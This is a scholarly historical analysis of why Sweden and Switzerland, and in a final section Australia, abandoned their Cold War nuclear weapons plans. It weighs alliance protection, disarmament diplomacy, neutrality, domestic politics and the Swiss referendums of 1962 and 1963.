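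In these talks, the Americans appear more as willing suppliers than as enforcers. A long supply agreement still gave Switzerland a lot to lose if it later built a bomb, because Swiss officials expected nuclear plants to provide at least half of the country's electricity. But a year before the talks, the Federal Council had already refused to fund the uranium search and centrifuge work that would have made the country less dependent on foreign suppliers.

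### Threats and guarantees in other countries

The political scientist T. V. Paul has a broader explanation that does not depend on a promise from Washington. In *Power Versus Prudence* (2000), he argues that many states able to build nuclear weapons give them up out of prudence. A new arsenal alarms neighbours and great powers, and their reactions can leave its owner less safe. A state in a long and dangerous rivalry may accept that risk, but a state in a calmer region has little reason to.

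Sweden's position did become calmer between the mid-1950s and mid-1960s. According to the Commission on Neutrality Policy, Norway and Denmark became better defended, West Germany rearmed, and the Soviet navy moved its main effort from the Baltic to the far north. Relations between the superpowers also became more stable after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Much as Paul would expect, some politicians, including Erlander from 1961 and the Swiss minister Willy Spühler, thought a bomb would make their countries less safe.

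The main objection is that Paul treats threats as given, as if every government would see the same danger and respond in the same way. In Switzerland, ideas about neutrality and the army's purpose affected what people regarded as a threat, and those ideas changed. People in Sweden also judged the same threat differently. In 1955 Swedlund and Östen Undén faced the same Soviet Union and disagreed about whether a bomb would make Sweden safer. The falling threat can help explain why support for the bomb weakened over the next ten years, but not why the opponents were already strong enough to block a decision in 1956.

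If guarantees produce restraint, protected states should seek the bomb less often than unprotected ones. Denmark fits this pattern. It joined NATO in 1949 and never considered acquiring its own arsenal (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025, *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region*). But Danish public opinion was also strongly anti-nuclear, and in 1957 Denmark refused to have even American warheads on its territory in peacetime. France does not fit the pattern, since it also belonged to NATO and built a bomb.

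Sukin reports in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* that statistical comparisons of many countries contradict each other on whether, and when, a security guarantee takes the place of a national bomb. Part of the problem is that these studies use formal defence pacts as a proxy for guarantees, so they would count Sweden in the 1960s as unprotected even if its officers believed otherwise.

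Sukin also tested whether guarantees can have the opposite effect. An online survey in April and May 2021 gave 1,233 people in Britain a scenario in which Russia attacked a NATO member, and varied how credible the American guarantee was. When the guarantee was more credible, respondents were more afraid that the United States would drag Britain into a nuclear conflict, and more supportive of investing in British nuclear forces. The respondents were ordinary citizens of a country that already had nuclear weapons, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a government without them would start a programme.

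A remark Sukin quotes from Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister from 1964 to 1970, bears more directly on Sweden. Healey thought a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95%. By that standard, American protection that nobody had promised should have reassured very few Swedes. So Swedish officers were either unusually easy to reassure or had other reasons for giving up the bomb.

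### Sweden inside NATO

Sweden joined NATO in 2024, which gave it the formal protection it had lacked during the Cold War. In October 2025, after press reports that some politicians wanted to revive the nuclear programme, the chief of defence, General Michael Claesson, denied that there was any such plan "right now". Allen (2025), in *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*, quotes him as saying that Sweden was part of NATO's deterrence and needed no further nuclear arrangement, which is what the protection view would predict.

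By then many Europeans doubted that the United States would keep its promises. *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and Its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) lists Sweden, Germany, Poland, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine as friendly states with at least some public debate about nuclear options. In an opinion piece for *The Spectator*, Wennstrom argued for a Swedish bomb and described two alternatives. Ebba Busch, the deputy prime minister, favoured a French or British nuclear umbrella covering the whole European Union, while the defence analyst David Carlqvist proposed a shared Nordic arsenal.

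In March 2026, however, OSW found no political or public backing in Sweden for a Swedish or Nordic weapon. The government was open to a larger European role for the French and British deterrents and to broader talks about European deterrence.

Swedes began to discuss nuclear weapons again when American protection looked less certain, which suggests that protection does matter. But most politicians responded by looking for another protector. That could mean that another country's protection is an adequate substitute for a national bomb, or that a Swedish bomb is now politically impossible whoever protects the country. Unlike in 1960, building a bomb would also mean breaking or leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Sweden has belonged to since 1970.

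### Who gave way first

The order of events in the 1950s and 1960s is a better test. If protection was decisive, the bomb's supporters should have given up because they had begun to feel protected. If domestic opposition was decisive, they should have given up once they saw they could not win.

| Date | Retreat from the bomb | Signs of American protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–56 | Social Democrats postpone the decision; Swedlund still wants the bomb | Planners expect Western help, but mostly late or indirect |
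| 1958 | Parliament allows only protection research; Conservatives do not press for a final decision | American officers become more open towards Sweden around the end of the decade |
| 1960–61 | The air force voices doubts; Erlander privately turns against the bomb | Eisenhower approves aid to Sweden, apparently without telling the Swedes |
| 1965–66 | Rapp seeks money for research; the government refuses to fund preparations | Rapp writes that Sweden cannot count on outside help |
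| 1968 | Parliament accepts that the bomb is not in Sweden's interest | The defence committee places Sweden under the nuclear umbrella |

The Social Democrats postponed the decision before American attitudes changed much. Ministers may well have thought it safe to wait because they already expected some Western help in February 1956, which would support the protection view. But Swedlund expected help too, so that belief can't explain why he wanted the bomb while Inga Thorsson and her allies opposed it.

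The timing fits the military better. The services began to disagree about the bomb around 1961, soon after the Americans had become friendlier. But the air force's recorded objection that spring was about money. In March 1967 Denney reported that Rapp still considered nuclear weapons necessary for an effective defence in the 1970s, but had recognised "political realities" and was fighting only to keep the option open. If Denney was right, Rapp gave ground because he could not win political approval for the bomb, not because he felt safe without it.

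The Conservatives' case is less clear. They had stopped pressing for a final decision two years before the American paper, though they still wanted the weapons, and in 1963 their leader backed the test ban. In May 1965 Hughes wrote that party leaders had avoided a decisive vote on the question because of opposition among the Social Democrats and the two centre parties, and because of hope for international arms agreements. He did not mention American protection, although he was writing for the American secretary of state.

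The evidence therefore favours the domestic explanation for the first delay, and probably for the military's retreat as well, with presumed American protection making that retreat easier to accept. Conservative Party or defence staff minutes from 1958 to 1961 could change this judgement if they showed that the bomb's supporters, before concluding that parliament would refuse, gave American protection as their reason for dropping it.

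## The case that a changed view of the nation's role decided it

By May 1965, when Hughes noted the Swedish parties' hope for arms agreements, Swedish diplomats had spent three years negotiating them in Geneva. Some scholars think this work changed how Swedes saw the bomb, and that Swiss views changed in a similar way. On this view, nuclear weapons might still have been useful to both armies in the mid-1960s, but they no longer suited the kind of country that leaders wanted to represent.

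### Sweden takes up disarmament

Sweden had proposed a pause in nuclear testing in 1957, but in March 1960 its foreign minister, Östen Undén, still saw the nuclear powers as the main actors in disarmament. In 1961 he asked Alva Myrdal, who had just returned from India, where she was ambassador, to work out a Swedish disarmament programme. According to Jonter's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama, she thought small states outside the alliances could not avoid responsibility, because their position between the blocs let them make proposals that might reduce the risk of war.

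The first result was the Undén Plan for an "atom-free club", whose members would promise not to develop, acquire or store nuclear weapons. Undén presented it to the United Nations in October 1961, although the Swedish government had not yet made that promise itself. The General Assembly adopted a resolution based on the plan on 4 December, with 58 states in favour. According to the nonproliferation researcher Johan Bergenäs, the resolution asked the secretary-general to find out on what conditions states without nuclear weapons would give up the option of acquiring them. The United States and most of its allies opposed it. Undén and Myrdal had never expected the club to succeed, but they wanted to push the nuclear powers towards a test ban and to get Sweden into the discussion.

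In June 1961 the United States proposed Sweden for a seat on the enlarged disarmament committee in Geneva. Jonter explains that the Americans feared Sweden might become the fifth nuclear power and thought an international role would strengthen Swedish opponents of the bomb. The role that supposedly replaced the bomb was therefore partly an American idea, meant to keep Sweden from building one.

### Weapons knowledge in Geneva

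The Eighteen Nations Disarmament Committee included members of both alliances and eight countries outside them. Sweden was the only Western country among those eight. Myrdal became Sweden's chief negotiator there in 1962 and minister for disarmament in 1967, according to PRIO's *Alva Myrdal, Research, and Nuclear Disarmament*.

In a 1961 memorandum she had written that a useful proposal had to meet at least two of three conditions: benefit both superpowers, break the current deadlock, and include an agreed system of control. Control was the hardest problem in the test ban talks. The Soviet Union wanted states more or less to inspect themselves. The United States wanted inspections by other nuclear powers and neutral countries, as well as a system for detecting explosions from a distance, which did not yet exist.

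Swedish scientists concluded that nuclear tests could be detected remotely. Their expertise came largely from the weapons programme, and the delegation included Jan Prawitz, a research engineer from FOA. Myrdal's husband, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, called his friend Lyndon Johnson, then the American vice president, to tell him about the latest detection methods. The American position moved towards the Swedish one, and in 1963 the superpowers and Britain agreed on the partial test ban. Jonter thinks Swedish mediation helped, but that giving Sweden all the credit would be naive, because the Cuban missile crisis had already alarmed Washington.

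The Geneva work also made it easier for Swedes who had wanted the bomb to change sides. Jonter, Rosengren and colleagues (2024), in *NATO and Nuclear Disarmament*, describe disarmament as a goal that both camps in the Swedish debate could support, and one that suited national pride in science and technology. In a 2022 article (abstract on Stockholm University's *Emma Rosengren* page), Emma Rosengren notes that people often associate disarmament with weakness and a loss of masculinity, and argues that Sweden built a new masculine image of itself by giving up the bomb. Engineers who had worked on a Swedish weapon could now help detect the superpowers' nuclear tests, and FOA set up a seismological station at Hagfors for this purpose in 1969.

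But people could support the new policy without giving up the old one. When parliament approved the test ban in November 1963, Social Democrats, Liberals and Centre members said that Sweden should do all it could to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and eventually eliminate them. Several Conservatives supported the treaty on the grounds that it did not rule out a Swedish bomb if the world became more dangerous.

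### The bomb as leverage

The Swedish government was at first sceptical of a treaty that would only stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, because it would confirm the monopoly of those that already had them. In Geneva in August 1965, Myrdal proposed a package that combined a non-proliferation treaty with a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. The last two measures would also restrict the nuclear powers.

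Because Sweden had the option of building a bomb, Myrdal had an argument that most countries could not use. She and the foreign minister, Torsten Nilsson, asked why countries able to build a bomb, such as Sweden, India and Switzerland, should promise not to if the nuclear powers would not accept limits. In February 1966 she told the committee that those drafting the treaty were writing an eleventh commandment, against carrying nuclear weapons, that only some states would have to obey.

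That same year the government refused FOA the money to prepare for a weapon, and Erlander had privately turned against the bomb five years earlier. Sweden was therefore bargaining with an option its leaders no longer intended to use. The threat may still have worked, since American intelligence expected until the summer of 1966 that the Swedish government would eventually authorise planning. The bargaining also gave ministers a reason to delay renouncing the bomb in public, so disarmament diplomacy helped to preserve Sweden's freedom of action for several years.

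The superpowers rejected the package. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty. Sweden supported a Mexican proposal to add a commitment to disarm, which became Article VI. It obliges all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Jonter and colleagues call the commitment vague but important in getting Sweden to sign. Bergenäs adds that Sweden, West Germany and Italy insisted on a right to leave the treaty at three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened a member's supreme interests.

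Myrdal was never fully satisfied with the bargain. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* treats her 1967 text "New Roads to Disarmament" as an early criticism of a system that lets a few countries keep nuclear weapons. But in December 1969 she asked parliament to ratify the treaty, and to do so unanimously, because agreement at home would help Sweden's disarmament work abroad. She cited a 1967 poll in which 73% of Swedes opposed a national bomb and 19% supported it. Sweden ratified the treaty in January 1970.

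### How Swiss neutrality changed its meaning

Switzerland had no comparable diplomacy. It was outside the United Nations and took no part in the Geneva talks. The case for a changed view of the nation's role there depends on how people talked about neutrality.

In a 2012 article, Ursula Jasper sought to explain Switzerland's decision to give up its nuclear weapons plans without assuming that the country faced an obvious threat that rose and then fell. She read all the publicly available government statements on nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1969, along with about sixty articles, pamphlets and reports by campaigners, officers and other groups. In her view, Swiss people had to work out what threatened them and what kind of defence a neutral country needed, and their answers changed.

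In its 1958 declaration, the Swiss government argued that nuclear arms would serve "the protection of our neutrality", in the translation on the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The reasoning was that a neutral country had no allies and had to defend itself, so its neutrality would be credible only if its army had the best weapons of the day. Campaigners on both sides of the popular votes could appeal to neutrality, and did, because the Swiss constitution mentions it without defining it. Benno Zogg reports in his chapter in Lottaz and Iwama that the foreign ministry obtained a legal assessment of whether neutrality obliged a country to acquire nuclear weapons, but the assessment reached no conclusion.

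By September 1963 the government was using different language, citing Switzerland's humanitarian tradition and the danger of fallout to health when it asked parliament to approve the test ban. In December 1967 Willy Spühler, by then foreign minister, told parliament that nuclear weapons were too destructive to be useful even in a local war. He saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a contribution to better relations between East and West, and thought neutrality obliged Switzerland to take part in dialogue. Armed neutrality, which had earlier meant having the most modern weapons, now required Switzerland to join international agreements.

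Jasper attributes part of this change to the Mirage affair. The army had been the unquestioned authority on how to protect the country, and the scandal damaged its standing. More people also came to doubt that any army could protect them in a nuclear war. Her explanation therefore overlaps with the one about military spending, since the scandal also weakened the budget for a bomb.

The change was incomplete, however. The government also told parliament in 1963 that the test ban would not restrict Switzerland in the near future, and it judged that staying out would be riskier because it would attract more attention. The defence ministry set up its working committee on nuclear questions in 1969, and officers formed another committee to oppose the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jasper's sources show officials using a new vocabulary, but some of those officials still wanted to keep the nuclear option.

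### Persuasion and pressure

Maria Rost Rublee (2009), in *Nonproliferation Norms*, offers a way to sort out these motives. Jacques Hymans explains nuclear decisions by how individual leaders see their nation, whereas Rublee looks at the expectations of other countries. She argues that the movement against the spread of nuclear weapons created an international social environment that changed how policymakers valued a bomb. It could do this in three ways:

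- **Persuasion:** policymakers come to want something different.
- **Social conformity:** they want the same thing as before but give it up to gain approval or avoid disapproval.
- **Identification:** they follow the example of a country that matters to them.

A government that has changed its mind about nuclear weapons should keep its promise not to build them even if other countries stop caring, but one that merely conformed to social pressure might reconsider. Rublee, who includes Sweden among her five cases, warns that countries may reconsider if the treaty system and the social pressures around it weaken.

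In Sweden, Undén needed no persuading. Erlander may have been persuaded, but hardly by an international norm, because his doubts began in 1957, a year before Ireland's first United Nations proposal against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Conservatives who accepted the test ban while keeping the bomb in reserve look more like conformists. Even the government's 1968 defence bill shows some conformity, since it left room to reconsider if other small countries acquired nuclear weapons.

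Identification with other neutral states and pressure played a larger part in the Swiss decision to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1969 Spühler told a parliamentary hearing that Sweden considered signing to be the "duty of a neutral". Once Sweden had signed, refusing would have isolated Switzerland even among the neutrals. Swiss officials also feared for their uranium supply. In 1965 Canada had pulled out of a uranium contract and France had broken off talks on another supply, amid demands for an official declaration that the material was for civil use. Zogg finds that industry and the energy ministry supported the treaty largely to protect access to fuel and technology.

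### Noble reasons for a forced decision

Leaders who give up a weapon because it costs too much, or because an ally protects them, have good reason to present the decision as a matter of principle. Sweden's decision does not obviously need a changed view of the nation's role to explain it. *How Sweden almost became a nuclear-armed state* (Habtom, 2022) attributes it to technical limits, doubts about the bomb's value as a deterrent, and political change. More generally, *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog, 2025) groups the existing explanations under national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits from the treaties, and domestic politics, and finds that researchers have not yet decided between them.

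This is a serious objection to Jasper's study, because public statements are better evidence of which arguments officials expected to succeed than of what moved them. Private records help, and they support the case more strongly for the Swedish disarmers than for the Swiss ones.

Undén opposed the bomb from the mid-1950s, years before the air force worried about its budget or the utilities chose light-water reactors, so his opposition was not a cover for a decision forced by cost. Rosengren and Jonter (2025), in an article summarised on the Stockholm University page, draw on diplomatic correspondence, personal notes and parliamentary records. They conclude that Myrdal's criticism of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was closely linked to Sweden's abandonment of the bomb, which makes her diplomacy hard to dismiss as incidental.

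It is much less clear that the new role caused the decision. Undén argued against the bomb largely on security grounds in a memorandum he circulated to the cabinet. He thought that owning one could provoke a preventive Soviet strike. Jonter also describes the disarmament policy of 1961 as a means of steering Sweden away from nuclear weapons, which implies that its leaders already wanted to move away from them. The policy then gave them something to offer the bomb's supporters, and a reputation they would have lost by changing course.

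In Switzerland, the private evidence points more to concerns about security and the economy. Spühler raised both in his objections behind closed doors in November 1963. He argued publicly about the duties of a neutral only four years later, after the Federal Council had refused in 1964 to pay for the weapons work. The closest thing to private evidence that the country's image mattered is Nello Celio's letter of May 1967, in which he worried about what the research would suggest. The new idea of neutrality probably helps explain why Switzerland signed the treaty in 1969, but it came too late to explain the 1964 refusal.

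Sweden's later history is another test. Jonter and colleagues recount that its disarmament role declined after the Cold War and that no government replaced the disarmament representative who left in 1991. Juntunen and Rosengren argue in *Naturalising nuclear deterrence* that joining NATO required Swedes to change how they saw themselves in relation to nuclear weapons. If their earlier self-image alone had kept Sweden from building a bomb, the plans should have regained serious support as that self-image faded. They have not, probably because Sweden is still bound by the treaty that Myrdal helped to negotiate and now has allies with nuclear weapons.

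## What the Swiss votes of 1962 and 1963 show about public control

Swiss voters, unlike Swedish voters, had a direct say on nuclear weapons. In April 1962 and May 1963 they refused, by wide margins, to limit their government's freedom to acquire them, yet Switzerland built no bomb. This is the hardest case for the view that the public stopped these programmes, because the only public that could give a binding answer chose to leave the option open.

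### The declaration of July 1958

In May 1958, before the government publicly committed itself to nuclear weapons, peace groups and several well-known Social Democrats founded the Swiss Movement against Atomic Armament. The movement decided to seek a constitutional ban through a popular initiative, which lets citizens force a national vote on a constitutional amendment if they collect enough signatures.

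Two months later, on 11 July, the Federal Council issued its declaration endorsing nuclear weapons for the army. It set no date for getting them, but told the military department to study the matter further and bring a proposal "at a suitable time".

Stussi-Lauterburg presents the declaration as a response to the campaign. He writes that the campaigners were collecting signatures before July, but according to Bolliger's short history of the first vote, *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (2010), they began in October. But they had decided on the initiative in May, so he could still be right about the government's motive. If so, the movement's first effect was to provoke the government into endorsing nuclear weapons in public.

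Many people took the declaration as a decision to arm. In August the Council said it had only decided, in principle, to examine the question further. The text allowed both interpretations, since it said the army should have the weapons but ordered only more study.

### Two proposals from a divided left

The movement's proposal would have banned the manufacture, import, transit, storage and use of nuclear weapons and their components in Switzerland. It divided the Social Democrats, as the bomb had divided their Swedish counterparts. The party's right wing publicly opposed the ban, while other leading members helped organise the campaign for it.

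*Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament* (Bolliger 2010), another article on the votes, describes how a special party congress in Lucerne that October tried to bridge the gap. The delegates rejected the ban and launched their own initiative to require a popular vote on any decision to equip the army with nuclear weapons. This kept the party together by changing the question to who should decide, whereas Tage Erlander had kept his party together by putting off the question of the bomb. Erlander also led a government, while the Swiss Social Democrats had no ministers in 1958 and could not stop anything from inside the cabinet. They got two of its seven seats at the end of 1959.

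The movement handed in 72,807 valid signatures on 29 April 1959, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale concernant le résultat* (1962). Nearly 40% came from the French-speaking cantons of Geneva, Vaud and Neuchâtel. The Social Democrats submitted 63,565 in July. Because the law gave priority to the initiative that arrived first, the ban went to a vote a year before the milder proposal.

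### The campaign over the ban

In July 1961 the Federal Council advised voters to reject the ban. It saw no obstacle to nuclear weapons in international law, ethics or neutrality. It thought they would deter an attacker, and that using them would not endanger the Swiss population much more than a conventional war would. It deliberately did not discuss how Switzerland might get the weapons, and said it had not decided to acquire them and was not about to. The upper house of parliament agreed unanimously, and only six members of the lower house supported the ban.

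Nationally, only the communist Party of Labour and the Swiss Peace Council backed the campaigners. The Social Democratic Party recommended a no vote, although its branches in Ticino and the mainly French-speaking cantons recommended a yes. Protestant clergy and scientists spoke on both sides. The officers' association campaigned hard against the ban.

Supporters called nuclear defence collective suicide and argued that a small country with a bomb would make itself a target. They said that the birthplace of the Red Cross should not seek such weapons, and that acquiring them would violate neutrality and draw Switzerland towards NATO. They also had to deny that they were serving communist propaganda.

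Their opponents called a ban premature because they expected engineers to soon develop small, "clean" nuclear weapons that would suit a defensive army and be morally acceptable. A voter could accept this argument without wanting Switzerland to buy nuclear weapons yet.

### The results

The figures below come from the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Votation no 199* (1962) and the Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale concernant le résultat* (1963). A constitutional amendment needed a majority of both voters and cantons, with some small cantons each counting as half.

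| | 1 April 1962: ban on nuclear weapons | 26 May 1963: compulsory popular vote before any acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| For | 286,895 (34.8%) | 274,061 (37.8%) |
| Against | 537,138 (65.2%) | 451,238 (62.2%) |
| Turnout | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Cantons for and against | 4 to 18 | 4½ to 17½ |
| Cantons with a yes majority | Neuchâtel 70.7%, Vaud 63.7%, Geneva 60.5%, Ticino 52.8% | Neuchâtel 69.5%, Geneva 64.6%, Vaud 59.2%, Ticino 55.9%, Basel-Stadt 52.0% |

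Support for the ban differed greatly between language regions. In 1962 it won about 63% of the vote across the four cantons that accepted it, three French-speaking ones and Italian-speaking Ticino, and about 30% in the rest of the country. In Obwalden, in central Switzerland, only 193 men voted for it and 2,934 against. But language does not explain the whole result, since Fribourg and Valais, which both have French-speaking majorities, clearly rejected the ban. It also had many supporters in mostly German-speaking cantons. Zurich and Bern together supplied more yes votes than all four cantons that accepted the ban.

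Turnout was low in the cantons that favoured the ban. Fewer than 40% of voters took part in Geneva and Ticino, compared with about 80% in Aargau, where voting was compulsory. But even if every eligible man in the four yes cantons had voted, with the same split between yes and no, the ban would still have lost by more than 200,000 votes.

Only men could vote, because Swiss women did not get the federal vote until 1971. If as many women as men had voted in 1962, about 65% of the women would have had to support the ban to give it a popular majority, and it would still have needed a majority of the cantons. Nobody knows how women would have voted. The results are therefore good evidence about Swiss men, but they don't show that the Swiss people as a whole endorsed the nuclear option.

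The first vote came more than six months before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the second seven months after it, though some writers place both after the crisis. The crisis therefore can't explain why voters rejected the ban in the first vote. It also did not obviously change many minds by the second vote, when most cantons voted much as they had before.

### The case against letting voters decide

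After the first vote, the government had to answer the Social Democrats' proposal. Under a 1907 law, parliament had the final word on the army's weapons. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung über das Volksbegehren für das Entscheidungsrecht* (1962), dated 18 June, defended that arrangement. It argued that a compulsory vote might cause a fatal delay even when nobody objected to the weapons, and that scientists and companies would be unlikely to begin expensive development work if voters might cancel it. It added that tactical nuclear weapons were becoming so small that people would soon regard them as ordinary arms, which needed no special procedure. The Council also complained that the phrase "nuclear weapons of any kind" might cover nuclear-powered tanks and aircraft.

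On 15 November the Council added the more sweeping argument that it would be irresponsible to expose the decision to "the passionate atmosphere of a public referendum", in the translation of Stussi-Lauterburg's history. Voters might also decide wrongly out of ignorance if the government kept the details secret, but disclosing them might lead a supplier to refuse to deliver the weapons or help an enemy learn how to counter them. The Council thought expert committees could examine the matter calmly and with all the information.

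Stussi-Lauterburg asks readers to consider the timing of this language, five days before President Kennedy lifted the naval quarantine of Cuba. The crisis may explain the tone, but it doesn't explain the policy, because in June the Council had already recommended rejecting the initiative.

The November report existed only because parliament was looking for a compromise. The committee of the lower house nearly agreed on one, according to the record of the debate of 13 December, the Swiss National Council's *Ausrüstung der schweizerischen Armee mit Atomwaffen* (1962). In September the committee split 11 to 11, and its chairman, Alfred Borel, cast the deciding vote to have the government examine an optional referendum. Parliament would decide on nuclear weapons, but citizens could demand a vote on the army's first acquisition of them by collecting signatures. The Social Democrats were willing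 to withdraw their initiative in return. In November the committee rejected the idea by 12 to 11. It would probably have failed even with the committee's support, since Bolliger finds that too few in the centre and right-wing parties backed it for it to pass.

Supporters of the compromise had good replies to the government. They said that an ordinary acquisition would be slow anyway, and that in an emergency the government could use emergency powers. Plans soon drawn up by the army supported the first point, since they spread a Swiss programme over 27 or 35 years. A few months' wait for a referendum could matter only if another country offered finished weapons for immediate sale. Supporters answered the objection about secrecy by saying that voters would be deciding a question of principle, for which the public facts mattered more than the confidential ones. The compromise text also excluded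 the nuclear-powered tanks, because it covered only weapons whose destructive effect came from atomic energy.

The secrecy argument is harder to dismiss. Voters don't need technical details to judge whether their country should ever own nuclear weapons, but they can't easily judge a particular weapon without knowing its price, its supplier and how the army would use it. In 1962 the government had told them none of this. But it could have addressed the problem by telling them more, at least about the cost.

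### The second campaign

The Social Democrats argued in 1963 that letting citizens vote on minor questions but not on nuclear weapons betrayed the idea of democracy. They added that the authorities often followed the army's leaders and experts uncritically. The initiative's opponents asked voters to trust their politicians, and accused its supporters of weakening the nation's will to defend itself and of still seeking a ban indirectly.

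The party put little effort into campaigning for its own proposal, and in German-speaking Switzerland it did not print a poster. The movement against atomic armament did much of the campaigning instead. It used the campaign to attack nuclear weapons in general, which made it easier for opponents to describe the vote as a second vote on the ban.

The 1963 result counts against the idea that voters wanted control over the decision. The proposal ruled nothing out, so even supporters of the bomb could have voted for it if they wanted a say. Yet its share of the vote was only three percentage points higher than that of the proposed 1962 ban. It received 12,834 fewer votes than the ban, and its share rose only because the number of no votes fell by 85,900. The feeble campaign probably lost it some support, but a margin of 177,000 votes is too large to blame on the campaign alone.

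### What the votes did to the programme

The government treated the first result as permission. Its June 1962 report said voters shared its view that the way to nuclear weapons must stay open in principle. That December, one of the two members who presented the second initiative to the lower house said the people had taken a clear position, so there was no need to debate nuclear armament again. After the second vote, the planners went ahead and even considered where in Switzerland they could test a weapon underground. The public knew little about this work.

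But the government had told voters that no acquisition was imminent, and before the 1963 vote it stressed that they were not deciding whether the army should have the bomb. It could not fairly claim afterwards that they had approved the bomb. The votes left the decision with parliament, and no government ever asked parliament to decide.

A more favourable interpretation for the bomb's opponents is that they lost the votes but made the bomb too risky politically. More than a third of voters had supported a ban that every large party opposed, and in parts of the country they were a clear majority. Borel told the lower house that some members feared deepening the misunderstandings between German-speaking Switzerland and the French- and Italian-speaking regions. Half his committee had been willing to change the law, partly to avoid another campaign. The movement could also have started a new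 initiative once the government chose a weapon, and the ban's opponents could no longer have called it premature.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it influenced the ministers who mattered. The minister most likely to have been influenced is Willy Spühler, a Social Democrat who, as president for 1963, signed the official report of the second result. Five months later he spoke against a Swiss bomb behind closed doors, but his objections concerned security and the economy, and he could have reached them without a referendum.

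The dates fit better with the view that the votes had little effect in either direction. The Federal Council was already holding the army back in 1960, two years before the first vote, and planning became more detailed after the second. The programme lost its chance of funding in 1964, with the Mirage affair. Fifteen months after voters followed the advice to trust their politicians with weapons decisions in May 1963, a parliamentary inquiry found that the government had misled parliament about the purchase of Mirage fighter jets.

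Public control therefore worked mainly through elected representatives and the budget, and it acted on an aircraft rather than the bomb. In 1964, members of parliament were considering an aircraft that already existed and whose cost was rising. Voters had earlier been asked about a weapon that had no price or delivery date and might never exist, and most preferred not to rule it out. The minority who opposed the bomb may have made ministers more cautious, but they did not stop it. The votes show that a democracy can abandon a weapons programme even if most voters did not want to rule it out.

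### The present initiative

Swiss voters will soon decide whether their country should join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a United Nations treaty in force since 2021 that bans the weapons completely. An alliance of campaigners submitted the initiative on 23 December 2025. Le News' *Swiss to vote on accession to UN nuclear ban treaty* (2025) lists the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Evangelical People's Party among its supporters. Unlike in 1958, the Social Democrats are backing a ban from the start. The proposed article, reprinted in GSoA's *Medienmappe Einreichung Atomwaffenverbot* (2025), would oblige the Federal Council to ratify the treaty. GSoA, a group that wants to abolish the Swiss army, appeals to the country's neutral and humanitarian tradition, much as the campaigners of 1962 did.

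Switzerland helped to start the diplomacy that produced the treaty banning nuclear weapons and voted for its text in 2017, but then hesitated to join. Schepers (2023), in *Switzerland, Nuclear Disarmament and the Origins of the Ban Treaty*, traces the hesitation to a 2018 government report. The report cited concerns about military cooperation with NATO countries and noted that a member of the treaty could not openly place itself under another state's nuclear umbrella if attacked. Some politicians in the right-wing Swiss People's Party have favoured joining in order to prevent closer ties with NATO.

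On 1 April 2026, the Swiss Federal Council recommended that voters reject the initiative and offered no counter-proposal (*Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative*, 2026). It called joining the ban treaty a purely symbolic act that could harm Swiss security, since no nuclear-armed state or military ally of one had joined. It also objected that a constitutional commitment would make foreign policy less flexible. The government made a similar argument in 1962, when it wanted to keep open the option of a Swiss bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty now forbids that, so the option at stake this time is protection by another country.

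The government counted 105,674 valid signatures, out of more than 135,000 that the campaign had reported. A survey found clear support for joining, according to Bluewin's *Swiss population clearly says yes to nuclear weapons ban*, but it was paid for by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which backs the initiative. The Federal Council told the foreign ministry to send parliament a formal dispatch by autumn 2026. Parliament has to consider the initiative before it goes to a vote. To pass, it needs a majority of both voters and cantons, which the 1962 ban failed to win.

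## What Australia shows about allies, cabinets and elections

Unlike the Swiss, Australians never voted directly on nuclear weapons, but they elected a new government in December 1972, which ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. Australia was also the only one of the three countries with a formal American alliance, the 1951 ANZUS treaty with the United States and New Zealand. Walsh points out that Australia made all its moves towards nuclear weapons in spite of that treaty. This counts against the view that American protection makes a national bomb unnecessary, since Australia should be the best of the three cases for it.

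### Asking Britain for the bomb, 1956–63

Walsh distinguishes between Australia's early attempts to get nuclear weapons from an ally and its work between 1964 and 1972 on an option to build its own. At the time of the early attempts, Australian officers expected tactical nuclear weapons to become normal equipment, and several NATO countries were seeking access to American ones. The officers argued that their forces would have only a secondary role if they could not use the same weapons as their allies. The alliance itself therefore gave them a reason to want nuclear weapons, and fear of abandonment had little to do with these early attempts.

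Frederick Scherger, the head of the air force, was the most determined of them. In August 1957 he asked his British counterpart about buying bombs, probably without Prime Minister Robert Menzies knowing. A month later the British chiefs of staff promised to support a sale. Several British ministries also favoured one, partly because Australia might buy British bombers to carry the weapons, and partly because they feared Australia would otherwise turn to the Americans.

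Menzies held the officers back. After his half-hearted talk with Harold Macmillan in January 1958, they kept discussing nuclear weapons with British colleagues, and in April the defence minister forbade them to do so without his approval. Menzies wavered that August, when he told a visiting British minister that having some tactical nuclear weapons would be "inescapable". But when Macmillan wrote offering to take the matter further, Menzies replied that the question of possession had not yet arisen and asked only for information. The following year his cabinet rejected a proposal to acquire tactical nuclear weapons.

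Britain might not have been able to help Australia, because it needed American consent to share anything based on American secrets, but Menzies never pressed hard enough to find out.

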